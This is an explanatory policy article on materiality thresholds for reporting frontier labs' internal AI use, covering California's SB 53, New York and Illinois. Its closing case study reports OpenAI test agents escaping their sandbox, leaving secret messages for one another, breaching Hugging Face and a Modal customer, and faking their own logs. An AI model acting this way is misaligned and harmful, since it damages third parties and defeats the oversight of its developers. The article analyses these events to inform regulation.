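# Materiality thresholds for disclosing internal use of frontier AI systems

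## Internal use of frontier models and what a disclosure threshold does

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and most people know them through products such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Employees of these companies usually work with a new model before customers do, often with permissions that no customer has. The companies now use the models to write much of their software and do a growing part of their research, but outsiders know little about this internal use beyond what the companies choose to publish. Some governments have started to require reports on it, including California's through its law SB 53. No developer could report every time an employee opens an unreleased model, so such a requirement needs a disclosure threshold, which is a condition that triggers the duty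 to report. Lawyers call the condition a test of materiality when it depends on whether information is important enough to a stated audience.

### Kinds of internal use

Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether to count a model that customers can also buy. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) of the safety lab Apollo Research defined it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that develops it. This definition excludes a model once it goes on sale, even if it continues to write the developer's training code. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) rejected the word "exclusively" for this reason in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks": AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and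 maintaining the systems that support this work. For a disclosure duty, it is more useful to define internal use broadly, as any use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not outsiders can also use it.

The most familiar case of internal use is a model awaiting release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public launch. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think these periods have since become shorter, but the evidence is thin. Their example is GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks, and they concede that OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

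Other models never reach the market. Meta kept TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, for its work on Instagram and Facebook. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Stix and colleagues expect more such cases because a company that sells a model able to speed up AI research also speeds up its competitors.

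Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models. These lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, or the filters that go with it, so they comply with whatever the user asks. They have legitimate uses, and Anthropic, for instance, used one in a trial of how much a model helps people with virology protocols, where refusals would have hidden what the model could do. But an employee with access to such a model has a tool that the company considers too dangerous to sell.

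Finally, a developer may give a released model wider permissions inside the company than any customer could give it. Stix and colleagues sort these into permissions to read, write and execute. A model might read the company's source code and security arrangements, write the code that will train its successor, and add that code to the company's systems without an engineer's approval. A rule that covers only unreleased models would not cover this use.

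Exempting testing and reporting only reliance would be difficult because the two overlap in practice. Testing a model means trying it to learn about it, while relying on it means using its output. A tester discards a bug fix that the model wrote, whereas an engineer merges it. But developers learn what a new system can do partly by using it for their daily work, a practice called "dogfooding", so the same session may be both a test and a day's output. Evaluation is also privileged work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the use of language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. A model that grades another model's answers can be part of a test and a training run at once. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent,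 to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

### The extent of internal use in late 2026

The share of Google's new code that AI generates and engineers then review rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were running 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task of many steps. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

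How much these agents can do alone is less clear. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that description, the intern works under human direction. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

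Companies use unreleased models for part of this work. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from agents inside the companies. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one company employee reported using internal AI tools to build about a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than one person could have made unaided.

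These figures are not interchangeable, because Google measures code, OpenAI measures working time, and Anthropic measures who leads a piece of work. Each company chose its own measure and publication date. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes measures of how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power, but it does not oblige competitors to publish the same.

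### The case for disclosure and its costs

The first argument for disclosure is that an internal model may have privileged access to training code, safety tests, security controls and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Delaney and colleagues consider the risk that the model acts harmfully on its own initiative and the risk that an employee misuses it. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or theft of the weights. Sabotage worries them partly because it could compound. A model that corrupts its successor's training data passes the fault on, and the developer may not notice for some time.

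Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability somewhat, which gives a company a reason to loosen them for its own staff, and the commercial reasons for keeping them (reputation and customer trust in the product) matter less for internal use. Stix and colleagues called this part of their account speculative because in 2025 they had almost no public evidence on how companies configured their internal systems. The argument is a weak basis for concluding that internal safeguards are poor, but a better one for asking companies about them.

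The remaining argument is that customers, journalists and independent researchers find faults in released products, but internal models get no such outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This example supports outside access more than disclosure, because Rein found the vulnerabilities by testing the system, and a written report from Anthropic could not have listed vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not found. Toner and colleagues worry more about strategic surprise, in which AI research speeds up greatly in secret and governments learn of it only from the consequences. They also caution, based on their workshop, that experts start from such different assumptions about how AI research works that new data may not settle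 their disagreement, though they still favor collecting it.

Disclosure also has several drawbacks, and the best documented is the exposure of trade secrets. A company that reports a shift in its computing power may reveal a new training run long before release. In fall 2026 Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR believed AI's own help explained much of the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its broadest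 conclusions about risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A thief or a misaligned model can use a detailed account of a monitoring system to evade it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish such details from descriptions of how a developer trains its models to behave, which generally don't expose specific weaknesses. They also see a risk of racing, because a company that learns that a competitor is shifting toward automated research may hurry to match it. A company that must publish what it finds about its own practices may also choose not to examine them too closely, for fear of embarrassment.

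Paperwork is probably the smallest drawback of reporting, at least for large developers. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the effort to go into the first inventory of internal models, and later reports to draw on tests and documents that the company produces anyway. They did not estimate the staff or money required, so this remains a guess. A more serious drawback is that outsiders without access cannot easily check a report, and a developer could understate its risks.

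### Five choices in a disclosure duty

Anyone drafting a disclosure duty must decide whom it covers, what triggers a report, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, how soon the report is due, and who receives it.

Coverage can depend on the company's size, the computing power behind the model, or the kind of work the model does. Disclosure can be triggered by a set date, a change in what the model can do or how staff use it, or an event such as a security breach. Set dates are easier to enforce. Disclosures triggered by change are more informative, but they rely on the developer to monitor itself. The developer usually decides whether a trigger has been met, since only it can see how the model is used internally. A regulator or outside evaluator could decide instead, but would first need the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic.

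Periodic reports can come too late when a model's internal period is short. Suppose a developer reports every 13 weeks, gives staff a new model the day after one report, and releases it six weeks later. The next report arrives seven weeks after the public launch, too late to warn anyone about the internal period. The same schedule would work fairly well for a six-month internal period, like GPT-4's. Very short deadlines, however, would require the developer to report before it knows much.

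The choice of recipient affects all the other choices. A public report has to leave out most trade secrets and security details, while a confidential report to a regulator can include them. A developer will also object less to a low trigger if competitors never read the report. Delaney and colleagues divide a single report this way, with material on misbehaving models suitable for a public summary and material on insider threats in a confidential annex.

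### Bright-line rules, standards and two kinds of error

The trigger can be a bright-line rule or a standard. A bright-line rule uses a number or a listed fact that anyone can apply without judgment, for example "report any unreleased model that more than 100 employees use". A standard uses general words, such as "material", "significant" or "extensive", that someone must interpret case by case.

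Bright-line thresholds are predictable and easy to check, but they become outdated. If a law passed in 2024 had required a report once AI wrote half of a company's new code, Google would have crossed the threshold in fall 2025, and the law would have required no further report as the share rose to 75%. A developer can avoid the headcount rule by limiting access to 99 employees. Headcount is also a poor measure of how much work the model does where agents do three days of work for every day a human works.

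Standards adapt better, but they invite argument over what they mean. One example would be a duty to report when AI "significantly" accelerates a company's research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated. The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, since a factor can be major without speeding up the whole process. But a company lawyer could cite the first as a reason not to file, and a regulator could cite the second as proof that the company should have filed. Better information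 would not always end the dispute. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Any disclosure threshold can fail by missing a use that matters or by requiring a report on one that does not. Raising the threshold usually means more misses and fewer needless reports, and lowering it does the reverse. Some triggers cause both errors because they are based on the wrong criterion. For example, "any use of an unreleased model" would cover every routine test but miss a released model with permission to rewrite the company's training code. Adjusting the number of users or hours would not fix this.

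A regulator who adjusts the threshold based on experience will tend to set it too high, because needless reports are easier to notice than missed uses. A missed use leaves no record outside the company. Officials can count needless reports, companies can complain about the expense of filing them, and an important report may go unread if there are too many.

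## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. The public does not receive these summaries, and the law leaves most of the judgments behind them to the developer. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share much of SB 53's wording.

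### Which models and developers the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (100 trillion trillion). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law covers a developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past this threshold, whether or not it releases the model.

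A second threshold, based on revenue, determines which requirements apply to a developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries about internal use. Smaller developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents and publish a short notice with each release. Revenue is an odd test for internal use because it comes mostly from sales. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and kept every model for its own research might have no revenue, and then it would not have to send summaries.

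Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
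- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

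Internal use can create a catastrophic risk under this definition, but many concerns about internal use fall outside it. A model that doubles the speed of a developer's research creates no such risk unless the developer can foresee a path from faster research to one of the listed harms. The law therefore mostly does not cover the scenario Toner and colleagues fear, in which AI research speeds up greatly in secret.

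The definition also leaves room for judgment, despite its specific figures. The figures measure the size of the harm, but the developer must decide whether the risk of that harm is "material", a word that SB 53 does not define. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an internal agent will cause $2 billion in damage. The damage is well over the limit, but SB 53 provides no test for whether that risk is material. US securities law has a test for materiality, but it depends on what matters to investors.

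### The review before extensive use

A large developer's safety framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, several of which involve internal use. The developer must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must describe how it secures the weights of unreleased models, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must publish the framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

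SB 53 does not define "extensively". In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply the company builds it into other systems, or how far it relies on the output. These measures can give different results. For example, a company relies more on a model that writes training code all day for twenty engineers than on one that tidies emails for five thousand employees, even though the second has far more users.

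This ambiguity is less important because extensive use triggers only a review inside the company, not a report to the state. A developer can also define extensive use in its own framework, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer then ignores that definition. But a developer that wants few reviews can choose a narrow definition or copy the law's vague wording.

### The three-month summary

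SB 53 sets a schedule for reports to the state about internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing, and the text does not require the office to approve the change.

This duty avoids most arguments over materiality because it applies regardless of the level of use or risk. But it depends on an assessment having taken place, so a developer that assessed nothing during a quarter has nothing to summarize, although it may have broken its own framework if it promised an assessment there. SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. It has no such list for the summaries, so a developer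 could arguably comply with a single paragraph that states its overall conclusion and does not name the models or the systems they can reach.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. To "deploy" a model means to give a third party access to use, modify or copy it, or to combine it with other software, so a sale to a single customer counts. A company's own staff are not a third party, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report for internal use, regardless of how many employees use the model or what permissions the model has.

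Giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment either. This exception covers, for example, METR's access to unreleased models in early 2026. The law does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a developer that shares a model with its parent company has deployed it.

### Critical safety incidents

The other route by which the state may learn about internal use is an incident report. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

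- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

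A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can amend its report to the office as it learns more.

The definition sets a high threshold for anything that happens inside a company. The theft of an unreleased model's weights is not a reportable incident until it leads to injury or a catastrophe. If an internal agent escapes its controls and damages another company's computers, that may not be reportable either, provided nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. An intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents later fell below this threshold.

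Only deception by a model is reportable before anyone suffers harm, so it is the part of the definition most relevant to internal use. But the developer itself judges whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that accepted that its model had falsified a log to hide a forbidden action would owe no report if it concluded that the risk had not materially increased.

### Confidentiality and penalties

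Safety frameworks and transparency reports are public. Developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

The public will probably learn more about incidents than about routine internal use. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The California Department of Technology directs developers to submit their internal-use summaries to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the public what the summaries contain. A developer may publish its own. The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services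 and the Attorney General pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may pass on.

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to file a required report, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow their own frameworks. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers, even though they too must report incidents.

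Detection may be a bigger problem than the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Employees who work on critical safety risks may be the state's best source of information about internal use, and SB 53 protects them if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

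### How the legislature narrowed the bill

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

SB 53 would at first have required developers to post any risk assessments of internal use on their websites, on a schedule they chose, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. The committee considered this particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. Its second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a September 11 hearing, lists this requirement among the provisions removed from the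 bill "to address opposition concerns".

| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of internal use | On the developer's website, with redactions | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
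| Deception to subvert controls, outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

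The change to the internal-use assessments left both the public and the state with less information. The July bill covered the assessments themselves, subject to redaction, while the enacted law requires only summaries. Confidential reports can be fuller than published ones, but the legislature gave up publication without requiring fuller reports in return.

The dropped rule on danger thresholds might have mattered even more. It would have required developers to report, within 15 days, the first time a model reached a level of dangerous capability or catastrophic risk defined in their own safety protocols. The rule would have covered unreleased models and applied even if no one had been hurt. No other provision in the bill came as close to a trigger based on what an internal model can do. Developers would still have set the thresholds themselves, but publicly, so outsiders could have compared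 them.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. However, the enacted law sets a default gap of three months between internal-use reports, whereas the July draft set no limit. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called this frequency unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They also argued that the revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did.

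The phrase "use it extensively internally" also entered the bill between the two hearings. The July draft required developers to describe how they would test for risks from internal use, but did not tie a review to the amount of that use.

### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required independent audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

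The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' required frameworks, transparency reports, and definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. New York's definition of a critical safety incident also follows California's wording, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York requires developers to report these incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps officials respond to a disaster, but it doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

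New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. They also share the cost of running the system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The register will list the companies but not the models they use internally.

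A new office within the department can write rules to implement New York's law, whereas SB 53 provides only for regulations that recognize equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. For internal use, this may turn out to be the most important difference between the two laws. The office could presumably issue a rule on when internal use becomes "extensive", a word that both laws use without defining. Developers active in both states might then apply that rule everywhere.

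Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the other two laws. It too requires incident reports within 72 hours and regular summaries of internal-use assessments. BillTrack50 gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027. Developers can depart from the three-month schedule for summaries only if the state's emergency agency agrees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft.

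Only Illinois requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so an audit cannot make up for a framework with few commitments. But if a company has committed to assessing risk before extensive internal use, an outsider will finally be able to check whether it did so.

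| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Quarterly | Every three months, or on a schedule that the agency accepts |
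| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

All three laws require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In *Regulating the Frontier*, the American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 comparison of the three laws, John Bailey supports mandatory transparency as a first step because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Such a standard would spare developers from having to comply with 50 different laws, but it would also spread California's definition of a critical safety incident, including its omissions, to the rest of the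 country.

### Cumulative changes and other gaps

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's rules and a proposed federal law as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. One is unclear scope, and their main example from the state laws is the undefined term "extensively". Another is that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist or what those models can do. Summaries do not solve this, because they give officials the developer's conclusions without the test results behind them.

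The remaining gap is that compliance checks happen at fixed points, while internal models can change every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January. Its engineers then fine-tune the model daily through February, connect it to new tools and build it into more of their work. By March, the model may be far more capable than when the company assessed it. But if the company considers each change immaterial by its own criteria, none triggers a disclosure.

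Suppose a developer counts a change as substantial if it raises a model's score on some test by at least 5 points, and then makes ten changes that each add 2 points. If the developer compares each version with the one before, no change reaches 5 points, and the model gains 20 points without a report. If it compares each version with the last one it reported, it must report after the third, sixth and ninth changes. SB 53 leaves the choice of baseline to the developer. By contrast, its threshold for computing power is cumulative, because later fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 operations.

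A cumulative baseline would work well only for changes that can be measured on the same scale. It is hard to combine a higher test score and a new permission, such as the right to merge code without review, into one total, although the permission may matter more than the score.

The text of SB 53 suggests that the gap is wider than Kwon and Casper describe. The developer's criteria for a "substantially modified" model apply to transparency reports, which are due only on deployment. A change to a model that stays inside the company therefore triggers no public report, even if the developer calls the change substantial. The next summary to the state should cover the change if the developer has reassessed the model by then. The law mentions "written updates, as appropriate" in connection with the summaries but does not specify when an update is appropriate.

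Three months is also a long time at the pace of work that METR found at Anthropic in fall 2026. Monthly summaries would arrive sooner, but they would be little better than quarterly ones if the assessment they summarized was out of date. To keep assessments current, a law would have to require a new one whenever the changes since the last one were important in total, and it would still need a definition of "important".

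### Proposals for revision

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and the state checking their claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The last recommendation bears most directly on internal use, because this automation would happen inside the companies, perhaps with models they never release. Some of the contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

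By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies. The review need not cover the word "extensively", the contents of the summaries or the definition of a critical safety incident.

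The Legislature itself may make a broader revision. In December 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on a proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

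## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. SB 53 had been in force for six months. California officials concluded that the breach fell below the law's threshold for a critical safety incident, so OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state as one. Most public information about the breach comes from voluntary statements by the two companies.

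### The test behind the breach

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) attributes most of the breach to a research model called Internal Model 1. This model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product, but OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its products from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

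ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for the answers. They found ways onto the internet, left messages for one another on a message board, and guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

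This was internal use in the broad sense, although nobody at OpenAI was relying on the model's work. A disclosure rule that exempted testing would not have covered it, nor would one limited to models awaiting release.

### What each company knew and when

The first signs appeared two months before the breach. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service. On May 26, an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On July 4, heavy use by agents knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

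The agents then moved on to other companies. On July 9 one of them took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. On July 10 agents found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, and on July 11 they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They spread through several groups of servers over the weekend.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, stated that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model had powered it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

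OpenAI's security team received its first alert about the activity on July 19, eight days after the agents started running commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents were also gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and on July 21 it notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, which OpenAI contributed to. OpenAI's fuller account of August 26 includes the warning signs from late May.

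### Why California did not count it as a critical safety incident

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI developer.

Most of the definition depends on harm that did not occur. SB 53's provisions on model weights and on loss of control both require death or bodily injury. OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for more than a week, but nobody was hurt, so the loss-of-control provision does not apply.

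The provision on catastrophic harm did not apply either. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with its public models and datasets. Rebuilding servers and replacing credentials costs money, but neither company's account suggests damage close to $1 billion.

Deception by a model can be reportable even if it injures no one, and the state's conclusion in this case is open to dispute. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. It is still unclear whether the testing exception applies and whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

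KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. It would clearly cover an April experiment that KQED also describes, in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to try to escape from a closed test system, and it did. On this reading, the exception does not apply to OpenAI's agents, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and nobody had asked the agents to escape. The unauthorized messages had also started during training, which is not an evaluation.

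The question of increased risk is harder. OpenAI could argue that the agents had a narrow goal, since they sought test answers and took little else. It could also point out that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when it gave them ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both kinds of conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about a possible loss of control. The ChatGPT figure also offers little reassurance about internal use, because OpenAI had not applied those protections to the test.

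A regulator could reasonably have required a report on these grounds. But SB 53 lets the developer judge first whether a report is required. Also, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems) published their main findings 16 days after Snow testified.

If the breach had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on what counts as "discovering" an incident. If the 15-day limit ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it would have expired on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. If it ran from May 26, when an agent first reached the internet, it would have expired on June 10, a month before the breach. The earlier report would have been far more useful, but a law that applies only after harm occurs would not have required it, because the agents had not yet harmed anybody.

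Snow's conclusion also concerned only incident reports. OpenAI still had to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and one of these might have mentioned Internal Model 1. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether one did. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date" whether any company was complying with SB 53.

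Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, though unfinished. He later told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The summer 2025 draft of SB 53 might have covered the incident, because it made loss of control reportable when it caused property damage of any amount, though it would still have been arguable whether compromised servers count as damaged property.

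### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

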